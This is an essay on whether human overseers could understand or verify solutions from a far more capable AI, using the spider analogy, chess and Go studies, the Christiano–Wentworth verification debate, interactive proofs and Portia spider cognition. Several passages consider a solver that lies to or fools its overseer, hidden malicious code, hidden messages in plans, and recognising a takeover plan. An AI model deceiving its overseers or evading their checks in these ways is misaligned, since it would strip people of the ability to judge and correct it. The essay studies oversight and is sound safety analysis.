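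Aaronson's argument has a firm basis, but it shows only that people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning step by step, perhaps over trillions of years. Deutsch's conclusion, like his dispute with Rees, is about understanding, but it is a conjecture. Aaronson's weaker result is still of some use to an overseer, because a person can check each step without understanding the whole, provided there are few enough steps.

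### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

A difference in speed alone could leave overseers far behind. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, from Aaronson's 2022 debate with the Harvard psychologist, who thinks the idea of superintelligence is incoherent, asks readers to imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson argues that if there were also sped-up copies of other geniuses, people would have little intellectual work left except to understand and implement the AIs' results. He says the AIs' lead over us would not be exactly like our lead over chimpanzees, "but not exactly unlike it either".

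People could understand any one result from this AI, as they understood Einstein's, but it would produce a great many. If a physicist needed a tenth as long to follow a piece of work as Einstein needed to produce it, one year's output would take a century to read. A hundred physicists could divide it up and read it in a year. An overseer can therefore compensate for a difference in speed by hiring more people, at least up to a point, but spiders could not understand flypaper however many of them there were.

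Pinker doubted that speed would achieve so much. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so he thought searching a thousand times faster would hardly shorten the time needed to find the right one. Aaronson answered that the imagined AI already had Einstein's talent for shortcuts before it was sped up. Pinker also argued that faster thinking wouldn't make particle accelerators or clinical trials produce data any faster, which is harder to answer. If a solver has to wait for experiments, its overseers also have time to look at the results.

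In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson considers a mind whose insight exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. Such a mind would think better as well as faster. Aaronson sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, a view also found in *Plenty of Room Above Us*. But average people use von Neumann's work, including the design of most computers, and students learn theorems that they would never have discovered.

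### Tools and inherited knowledge

Deutsch's reply to Rees relies on pencil and paper, and the capacities of an unaided person are a poor guide to what people can understand. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, because the intermediate results do not fit in working memory, but a twelve-year-old can do it on paper. Instruments extend the senses as paper extends memory. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or feel a magnetic field, but physicists know a great deal about both.

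The largest addition is probably what people learn from their predecessors. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and physics students now learn the theory in a term or two. Writing and teaching partly overcome one of the constraints Griffiths identifies, that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Deutsch told Patel that someone who thought mainly in terms of pride, manliness and fear, as he supposes many prehistoric people did, would have to learn not just English but a whole culture of logic and mathematics to understand quantum computers. Understanding therefore depends heavily on inherited knowledge, and a superintelligence that solved problems in a comprehensible way would add to that knowledge.

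Tools do not always improve their users' understanding. One participant in the forum discussion argues that Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because the important points went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. Someone who operates a machine that does all the reasoning gets only an answer. Aaronson makes a related point to Pinker, saying that we can regard aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools because we can still do so much that they cannot. Tools therefore best help an overseer follow a solution when they leave some of the reasoning to the overseer.

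### Why people do not trade with ants

Language may separate people from spiders as much as any of this. A common reply to the hope that advanced AI would find it worthwhile to trade with people is that humans don't trade with ants. This suggests that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything we want. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, says she thinks this explanation is broadly wrong.

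Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as clearing the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or mending cracks in places nobody can reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and guesses that it would work for $5. For that it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. The trade doesn't happen because we can't tell the ants what we want or that we would pay for it, whereas AI systems can already talk to us. Ants may also lack the concepts needed to trade, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes.

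Grace considers the objection that a superintelligence would have so many concepts we lack that it would see us as unable to communicate. She replies that useful trade needs very few concepts. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would save the ants' lives, both sides would gain. She concedes that AI systems may eventually do everything people can, in which case we would have less to offer them than ants have to offer us.

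Her subject is trade, but language matters to oversight for the same reason. An overseer can tell the solver what they want, ask why a step is there and object to a side effect. A spider that wanted the flies gone but the web left alone could not say so. Judging a solution may take more concepts than making a trade, though, and asking questions is less useful if the solver lies.

### Teaching grandmasters what a program knows

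In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn superhuman ideas, a question usually argued from imagined cases. They took ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, and taught them to four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

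AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared continuations it rated higher with ones it rated lower, and recorded the activity inside its neural network at each step. They then looked for patterns of activity that were consistently stronger in the higher-rated continuations, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Positions illustrating it had to help another AI program, which had not already learned the concept, play similar positions better. The pattern also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between humans.

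In one example, White's queen and rook are in position to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to solve positions of this type on their own. After studying AlphaZero's moves, they found its choices more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The researchers gave them no verbal explanation, and say these concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them.

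This is good evidence that expert humans can learn something that no human had taught or discovered. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), described AlphaZero's additional knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment cannot support so general a claim, because the researchers threw out any concept that their test program failed to learn. Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they discarded. The study also had only four participants, and it measured how often they agreed with AlphaZero. They were among the best chess players alive, and an overseer will often be much further behind the solver than they were behind AlphaZero.

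### Human Go after 2017

Go provides evidence from many more players. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a version of the program AlphaGo in 2017. He said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", though people had been improving their tactics for thousands of years.

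Professional players then improved quickly. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite play, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professionals' moves had been fairly stable until a free program based on the new methods came out in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points above where it had been. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

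Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman AI arrived, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had recorded before. New moves also became associated with good play. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison makes it likely that the program caused the gains, but military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practise.

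What the players learned is less clear. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says Shin and colleagues argue that players improved their reasoning rather than blindly copying the programs. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have converged steeply on those of the programs since 2017, and a player who memorises a program's moves will get good grades from a similar program. Jacobs writes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that chess masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences they have checked with an engine.

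Learning from the programs has not brought people close to their level either. Jacobs puts Stockfish, the leading chess engine, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against it. People can evidently learn a good deal from a solver and still be unable to judge most of what it does.

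### Strategies that are hard to find and easy to learn

Deutsch gave Patel the example of a dog caught in a bush, which shakes itself but has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. People have the concept but do not always use it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, built an experiment around this weakness. They paid 1,155 people to move through networks of linked nodes, where each move won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each.

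The participants played in 30 groups, each with five generations, and from the second generation on they could choose someone from the previous one to watch and copy. Half the groups were all human, and only one of the 600 people in them discovered the best strategy. The other 15 groups each had three machine players, only in the first generation, which had learned the strategy in under five minutes by training on 1,000 networks. In nine of these groups, people were still using it in the last generation. Between about 30% and 50% of participants in the mixed groups could state the strategy in words, so many of them were doing more than imitating.

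Almost nobody found the strategy, yet people who had seen it could learn it, explain it and pass it on. A spider that watched someone hang flypaper would do none of these things. But Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that the strategy would be easy to learn and its advantage would show in the scores. They contrast the task with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions but have not yet turned them into new intuitions about how proteins fold.

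Some physicists expect more cases like AlphaFold. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a new book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen predicts that computers will soon produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn finds this unacceptable because he thinks the purpose of physics is to understand, but he hopes new tools will break the solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, admits in the same excerpt that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. A scientist who could solve problems but not explain the method to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

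An overseer might not need to understand a solution fully. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI is likely to develop concepts strange to us in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have often replaced their own concepts with better ones. It is less likely to develop strange concepts for dogs, tables and people, since the features we already use to recognize a dog, for example, may be the best ones available. If so, an overseer might be unable to learn the theory behind a new machine but could still understand a statement of what it would do to the people living nearby. The essay adds that a system that has to translate its reasoning into familiar terms has an opportunity to mislead.

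## Whether checking a solution is easier than finding it

An overseer who cannot learn the theory behind a solution may still be able to check it. How much that helps depends on whether checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Writers on AI usually phrase this as whether verification is easier than generation. Yudkowsky thinks people could not check any AI output powerful enough to matter. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, thinks that in almost every field, judging work is much easier than doing it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong.

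### Yudkowsky's claim and Christiano's reply

*AGI Ruin*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. In it, he argues that no pivotal output from an AI is both "humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. Such an output would enable a pivotal act, an action with a large enough effect to make the world safe from other dangerous AI systems. His reasoning, which builds on his argument about rich domains, is that if a plan achieves something people could not already achieve, the AI must know something they don't, if only that these actions lead to that result.

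This is a strong argument against judging a plan by inspection. But Yudkowsky asks for an overseer who can work out all of a plan's effects in advance, and most checks need much less. The owner of the locked safe also lacked a fact that the stranger knew, but could still test the number by dialling it. Whether an overseer can check a pivotal act depends on whether there is a comparable test for it.

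Christiano replied in 2022 that the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because it did not match experience in research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists find it far easier to confirm that general relativity explains their observations than to invent the theory. Someone who could never build a quantum computer can run experiments on one. He added, however, that a software reviewer needs to be able to use the program, get clear explanations from its author and ask for good tests, and that a machine-learning paper often doesn't contain enough data for a reader to judge it.

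His critics cited cases where checking had failed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Others said that non-experts do not know which questions to ask. A customer who cannot program can see that an app runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later.

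Critics also asked what happens when the solver is trying to deceive. Christiano answered that it is probably much harder to build a computer chip that only seems useful than to build a useful one, and that a third party could expose the fake more easily than its maker could design it. That is plausible for chips, which buyers can test on their own programs, but less so for a plan whose effects take decades to appear.

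One participant agreed that checking a solution is much easier than finding it but doubted that it is easy enough. If people would need a million years to find a solution and a thousandth of that to check it, the check would still take a thousand years. Christiano's examples mostly compare finding and checking for people of similar ability, so they are weak evidence about a solver far more capable than its overseer.

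### Programs that halt

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution seems easier than finding one because people draw on a biased sample of problems. The usual examples, such as solving equations and guessing passwords, belong to a class that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check. Wentworth therefore doesn't find it very impressive that checking is easier than finding for these problems.

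His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and then stops. But Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

A reply to the post compares this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what counts as height, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, an overseer could send back any program that does not obviously halt. Another reply says the solver should supply a proof with the program, and the overseer can reject any proof that is too hard to check.

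Prime numbers show how much supporting evidence can help with checking a solution. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Recovering them is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes the reverse case. It is easy to produce a product of exactly two primes, but very hard to confirm that a given large number is one. But whoever made the number knows the two primes, and sharing them makes the check easy. An overseer should therefore ask for evidence as well as a solution. This makes the halting example much weaker, at least when the solver can produce such evidence.

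Defenders of the post answered that checking becomes hard when a solution has to work in every case and somebody may have designed it to fool the overseer. They said reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant death. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough when people delegate work to an AI.

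Both sides agreed that writing secure software is easier than confirming that somebody else's is secure, and that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody reports it. Alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he proposes having one AI system point out possible bugs in another's code so that a person can decide whether each one is real. But one commenter asked how repeatedly reporting and fixing flaws could ever justify believing that none were left, and nobody in the discussion gave a good answer. In practice, engineers often avoid the problem by restricting what they accept. For example, many websites let users post simple formatting but not raw web code, because harmless code is hard to tell from harmful code.

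The two sides also disagreed about whether there are flaws that people could not recognise even when pointed out. The optimist had looked at entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could quickly see the trick once they knew where it was. The pessimist replied that people would not notice the worst kind of flaw, so the lack of known examples proves little. The optimist then suggested looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. This seems useful, because regularly finding hundred-hour flaws would be a warning even if nobody ever identified one that people could not recognise.

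### An argument about an air conditioner

Wentworth returns to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using ordinary purchases as his example. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find defects that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. Buyers do not notice these defects, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects the same problem if people delegate safety research to AI.

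Commenters objected that Wentworth had changed the question. They argued that a person can tell that a chair is comfortable far more easily than they can make one, even if the chair has a hidden defect. Wentworth answered that he had often sat at a desk with his neck at an awkward angle and noticed nothing until it hurt, and that even then it took some effort to work out why. He said the easily checked properties of a product do not usually include everything that matters to its owner.

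Wentworth and Christiano tested one such case in 2022. *Preregistration* describes their disagreement over single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Wentworth thought a second hose, drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away, would be a large, cheap improvement that buyers had failed to demand. Christiano thought the improvement was modest, citing official efficiency ratings and a product reviewer's tests. Both turned out to have weaknesses. The reviewer had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, and the official test put 80% of the weight on conditions where it was just 3°F warmer outside than inside.

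Wentworth added a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own air conditioner and said in advance that he would measure the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. He expected the difference to be at least 50% greater with two hoses than with one, and probably about double. Christiano expected it to be 33–43% greater. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that it was 10% greater with the fan on low and 19% greater with the fan on high, so both predictions were too high.

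A control run explained why. With the machine switched off, the room was still 13°F cooler than the air outside, probably because of cooler rooms next to it, so much of the difference Wentworth had measured did not come from the air conditioner. Relative to the control run, adding the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. But Wentworth chose this comparison after seeing the data, and he admits that readers should be suspicious of it. One commenter added that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which was all most buyers wanted.

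The episode supports both sides. Wentworth needed only thermometers and cardboard to test a machine he could not easily have built. However, the reviewer, the official raters and Wentworth all had trouble measuring one property of a familiar appliance, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. Wentworth's main lesson was that a chosen measure will fail to capture what its author intended, "especially on your first try".

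### What NP means

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example of a puzzle that is slow to solve and trivial to check. The solver fills a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. To check a filled grid, a person looks through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and makes sure the original clues are still in place. A puzzle with 30 clues has 9<sup>51</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup>, ways to fill the remaining squares.

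Computers solve ordinary-sized sudoku easily because they rule out most ways of filling the grid without trying them. The theory is about how the work grows as the grid gets larger. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a large sudoku grid has a solution is a problem in NP, and the filled grid is the evidence.

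P is the class of problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without such help. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker who can find the answer needs no evidence. Most computer scientists think NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. So although solving a large sudoku grid seems much harder than checking a completed one, an undiscovered method might make solving fairly quick too.

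The definition requires evidence only for "yes" answers. Nobody knows of a general form of short evidence that a large sudoku grid has no solution. A commenter on Wentworth's halting post makes a similar observation about the claim that a plan contains no hidden message. A single example would expose a hidden message, but nothing equally short would show that there isn't one. For the same reason, a bug report is easy to check, but a claim that software has no bugs is hard to check.

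### Checking a matrix product

In some cases an overseer can check an answer with a small fraction of the computation needed to find it, even if the solver is dishonest. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described one of the simplest cases in 1977. Suppose a solver multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are square grids of numbers, and says that the product is C. The school method takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> additions and multiplications for matrices with n rows and n columns, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> for n = 10,000.

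To check C without repeating the multiplication, the overseer tosses a coin n times and records the results as a column r of zeros and ones. The overseer then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is the true product, the two columns always match. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about 2n<sup>2</sup> operations, so the three multiplications take about 6n<sup>2</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>8</sup>. Twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses take about 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the work of the full multiplication.

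If C is wrong, each round has at least an even chance of exposing it. C then differs from the true product in at least one entry, and one coin toss decides whether that difference counts towards the result. Whatever the other tosses were, at most one of that toss's two outcomes can make the error cancel out. The chance that a wrong matrix passes 20 rounds is therefore at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, slightly less than one in a million.

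This bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one that a superintelligence designed to pass, provided the solver cannot predict or influence the coin tosses. The overseer does not need to know how the solver multiplied the matrices or where it might have cheated. So deception does not always make checking hard, contrary to what some of Wentworth's defenders suggested.

### Questioning an all-powerful prover

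Other claims have no known short proof. Suppose a logical formula has 100 variables, each true or false, and the claim is that exactly K of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible settings make the formula true. A list of K settings could be far too long to read, and it would not rule out others. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a technique that lets a weak checker test such claims by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

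The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes x times y. This gives a polynomial that equals 1 for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for every other setting, so K is the sum of the polynomial's values over all settings. Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when the variables are numbers such as 7 or 5,000.

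The prover states K. The checker then asks for a shorter polynomial, g(x), that gives the total for any value x of the first variable, with the other 99 variables still summed over 0 and 1. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = K. If K is false, the prover can pass this test only by sending a false g. Next, the checker picks a random number r from a huge range and asks the prover to justify the value g(r), which is the same kind of claim with one fewer variable. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a false g will almost certainly give a false value at r, and the prover will then have to defend another false claim. After 100 rounds, every variable has a number, and the checker can calculate the polynomial's value without help. If K was false, the prover's final claim will almost certainly differ from that value.

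For a formula with 400 short clauses, two different versions of g can agree at no more than 400 points. If the checker picks from more than 2<sup>100</sup> numbers and uses arithmetic that keeps the numbers from growing, the chance of a lie going undetected through all 100 rounds is less than 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

Adi Shamir soon extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. PSPACE includes deciding whether a player can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves. A checker can therefore test whether a strategy beats every possible reply, even though there are far too many replies to examine. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that recognising the first half of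 a plan to take over the world might be a problem of this type.

In this setting, the capability gap is as large as possible, but the checker still learns whether the claim is true. A large gap alone therefore does not put every solution beyond checking. This counts against the most general version of the spider argument, although the spider itself could not check a claim this way because it cannot do the arithmetic or ask the questions.

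The prover in the theorem also has unlimited time and memory, and in the general case an honest prover must do an enormous calculation to answer. A real superintelligence would have limited time and memory, so it might have good reason to believe that a plan would work without being able to prove it this way. Interactive proofs have still inspired proposals for oversight, including debate between AIs.

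### Results from October and November 2026

AI systems have recently settled several questions about how large the gap between finding and checking is. One was about 3-SAT, a problem in NP that asks whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true. Each clause of the formula contains three variables or their negations, and at least one of the three must be true. Checking a setting takes a single pass through the formula. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

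OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations in October. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method that also counts the settings that work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, apart from a polynomial factor, as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), where n is the number of variables and O stands for an unstated constant. This grows more slowly than any exponential, but only just. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n reached about 10<sup>77</sup>. The refutation therefore narrows the gap in theory, but it does not make finding a solution nearly as quick as checking one.

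Experts' response to the refutation supports Christiano's view. Researchers had failed to settle the hypothesis for 27 years, but within days of seeing the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Impagliazzo told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that AI would now do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain. He expected this division of work to last only until next year.

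The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes work that grows as n<sup>3</sup>. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot be below 2, because the product has n<sup>2</sup> entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. If they are right, multiplying large matrices would take hardly more work than checking the product with Freivalds's test.

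OpenAI's models have proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. In October they lowered the upper bound to 9/4, which narrowed the gap between finding a product and checking one. In November they proved that the exponent cannot be lower, so the gap cannot close. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two matrices takes at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that Aaronson was less surprised by the figure of 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

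For large enough matrices, finding the product is therefore provably harder than checking it. But for n = 10,000 the lower bound on finding the product is only 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations, far fewer than the 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> in Freivalds's 20 rounds, so the theorem does not guarantee that checking takes fewer operations at that size. It does take fewer than finding the product by the school method.

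A third result comes closer to P versus NP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes two proofs, released on the same day by Anthropic and OpenAI, about a quantity called the permanent. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, and larger matrices follow the same pattern. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a polynomial number of steps. Lund and his colleagues had shown that a weak checker can confirm a permanent by questioning a prover, so here too finding is provably harder than checking when only those operations are allowed. Other methods might be faster, however. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result does not resolve P versus NP.

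### Plans without a specification

Freivalds's test works because "C is the product of A and B" has only one meaning. An interactive proof likewise needs a formula or a game with written rules. Wentworth gives the example of wanting to buy the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write a test that only the best fridge would pass. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best, he could not check the proof either, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about them.

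Wentworth concludes that choosing a fridge is not in NP. A commenter replies that it is not a problem in the sense used in complexity theory, because nobody has stated it exactly. If so, we can't use theorems about NP or PSPACE to determine whether a choice of fridge is easy or hard to check. The commenter seems right, but this does not help an overseer much. "This plan is good for people" is even less exact than "this fridge is best for me", so no test like Freivalds's applies to it.

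An overseer can still write exact requirements for parts of a plan, such as the dose of a drug or the load on a bridge, and reject any plan that doesn't meet them. Wentworth accepts that some desirable properties are easy to check, but says the whole approach can fail because of a single property that people's survival depends on but that they cannot check.

Even an exact requirement covers only what its author thought to ask for. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed a second major result inside the proof while reading OpenAI's matrix paper. It concerns how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect a repeated item in a list, a question on which researchers had made almost no progress since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone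 there had noticed it. This extra result was welcome, but a harmful addition to a plan could go unnoticed in the same way.

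## What real spiders can do and what a comparison of species can prove

The theorems about provers and checkers hold for any checker that can do the arithmetic, but the spider analogy depends on facts about two particular species. Spiders were using poison and traps long before people existed, which is awkward for the analogy because its standard examples of methods beyond a spider's imagination are manufactured poisons and baited traps.

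Nearly all spiders have venom. *Worldwide Web* reports an experiment in which an invasive spider, the noble false widow, was housed with spiders of four other species. It killed between 70% and 100% of them, depending on the species, and the paper credits its potent venom and its ability to adjust how much it uses. Several spider toxins attack the sodium channels in an insect's nerves, the same channels that many of our household fly sprays jam open.

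The adult female bolas spider builds no web. At night she hangs from a thread, holding another thread with a drop of glue on the end, and lures male moths with chemicals that imitate the scent of a female moth. When a male arrives, she swings the glue at him. In 2002 Kenneth Haynes, Kenneth Yeargan and colleagues described how one American species catches two main kinds of moth, which fly at different hours and follow different scents. The spider gives off less of the early moth's scent as the night goes on, which helps because that scent deters the later moth.

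People also catch moths with imitation scents, though at first they were much worse at it. Adolf Butenandt's group needed about 20 years and half a million silkworm moths to identify the first insect sex attractant, which they announced in 1959. Chemists then applied the same methods to hundreds of other insects, and factories now make the scents by the kilogram, whereas a bolas spider can produce only the few scents its ancestors evolved.

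People can also change their methods much faster than spiders can. *An estimated 400–800 million tons of prey are annually killed* describes how moths escape ordinary webs by leaving their loose wing scales stuck to the threads. The bolas spider's large, runny drop of glue soaks through the scales, but it evolved over many generations of natural selection. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT in the late 1940s, within a few years of its introduction, and chemists replaced it with other compounds. They had a theory of how the poison worked and could revise it within a lifetime.

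The human methods therefore add chemistry, manufacturing and an understanding of the victim that people can revise. This complicates the analogy's examples but doesn't refute the analogy. A venomous spider has no general concept of poison, and its venom doesn't help it judge whether a can of insecticide is dangerous.

### Choosing a route in advance

The most impressive evidence of spider intelligence comes from *Portia*, a genus of tropical jumping spiders with excellent eyesight. They mainly eat other spiders, often after invading their webs, and sometimes take a long detour to reach a good position for an attack.

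Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether *Portia* could pick the right route before setting out. Each test began with a hungry spider on top of a platform 25 centimetres high, where it could see a lure, a dead spider hanging over a dish. Two bent metal rods led up from the floor, each to a different dish, and only one dish had the lure. The spider had to climb down, losing sight of the lure, then cross the floor and climb one of the rods. In some layouts the correct rod began on the opposite side of the platform from the lure, or the spider had to walk past the wrong rod to reach the correct one.

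The spiders had grown up in the laboratory and took the test only once, so they could not have learned the answer by practice. Those that climbed a rod usually climbed the correct one, and the preference was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of layouts. However, many of the 624 spiders chose neither rod, and most of those wandered around the base and walked off. Almost half of the spiders that chose the wrong rod gave up at the top of its first upright section. They could not see the lure from there, and nobody knows how they could tell they had made a mistake.

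*Arthropod Intelligence* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews a later experiment that gave a clearer result. Each spider looked from a tower at two displays, one of dead spiders and one of leaf pieces, and the experimenters removed both as soon as it started down. Of the spiders that chose a path, 251 took the one that had led to prey and 15 took the other.

This apparent planning may not require anything like a map. Tarsitano and Jackson searched for a simple rule that would explain the choices and found none. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew later recorded where the spiders looked, and suggested that two rules could explain much of this scanning. A spider keeps turning to look along a horizontal rod that leads away from the prey, and turns back when its gaze reaches the end. These rules would make it look longer at an unbroken route than at a broken one.

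### Trial and error in another spider's web

Inside another spider's web, *Portia* plucks and shakes the threads to deceive the owner, sometimes by imitating a small trapped insect. It eats many kinds of spider, and a signal that draws one kind closer may not work on another. Jackson and Wilcox (1993) report in *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* that *Portia* starts with a wide range of signals and then concentrates on those that get a useful response, which it may see or feel through the web. They call this "at least a limited form of learning".

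Other experiments tested whether *Portia* could use trial and error on a problem it would not meet in nature. The experimenters put a spider on a small island in a tray of water. It could try to leave by leaping or swimming, and they had decided at random which would succeed. If it chose correctly, they made waves with a plastic scoop to push it towards a surrounding ring of dry land. If it chose wrongly, they pushed it back to the island. The spiders usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed.

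Cross and colleagues report that seven related species that use deceptive signals could do this, but two species not known to use such signals showed no sign of it. Within one species in the Philippines, spiders from a lowland rainforest, where they meet many kinds of prey, relied on trial and error more than spiders from a highland pine forest, both when hunting and in the tray. The researchers suggest that the spiders had become able to use a skill that evolved for hunting on other problems.

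This is the closest behavior to checking in the spider literature. *Portia* acts, observes the result and uses it to decide what to do next. But the result has to come while the spider is still watching. It cannot leave one web alone for comparison, write anything down or ask another spider whether it got the same result. Testing an insecticide whose harm appears a month later would require at least some of these abilities.

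### One, two, many

In *Representation of different exact numbers of prey by a spider-eating predator*, Cross and Jackson (2017) tested whether young *Portia* only five millimetres long keep track of how many prey they have seen. Each spider saw a group of prey from one tower, then took a detour that ended with a climb up a second tower with opaque walls. During the climb, the experimenters either changed the number of prey or left it the same, then recorded whether the spider crossed the last ramp to the prey.

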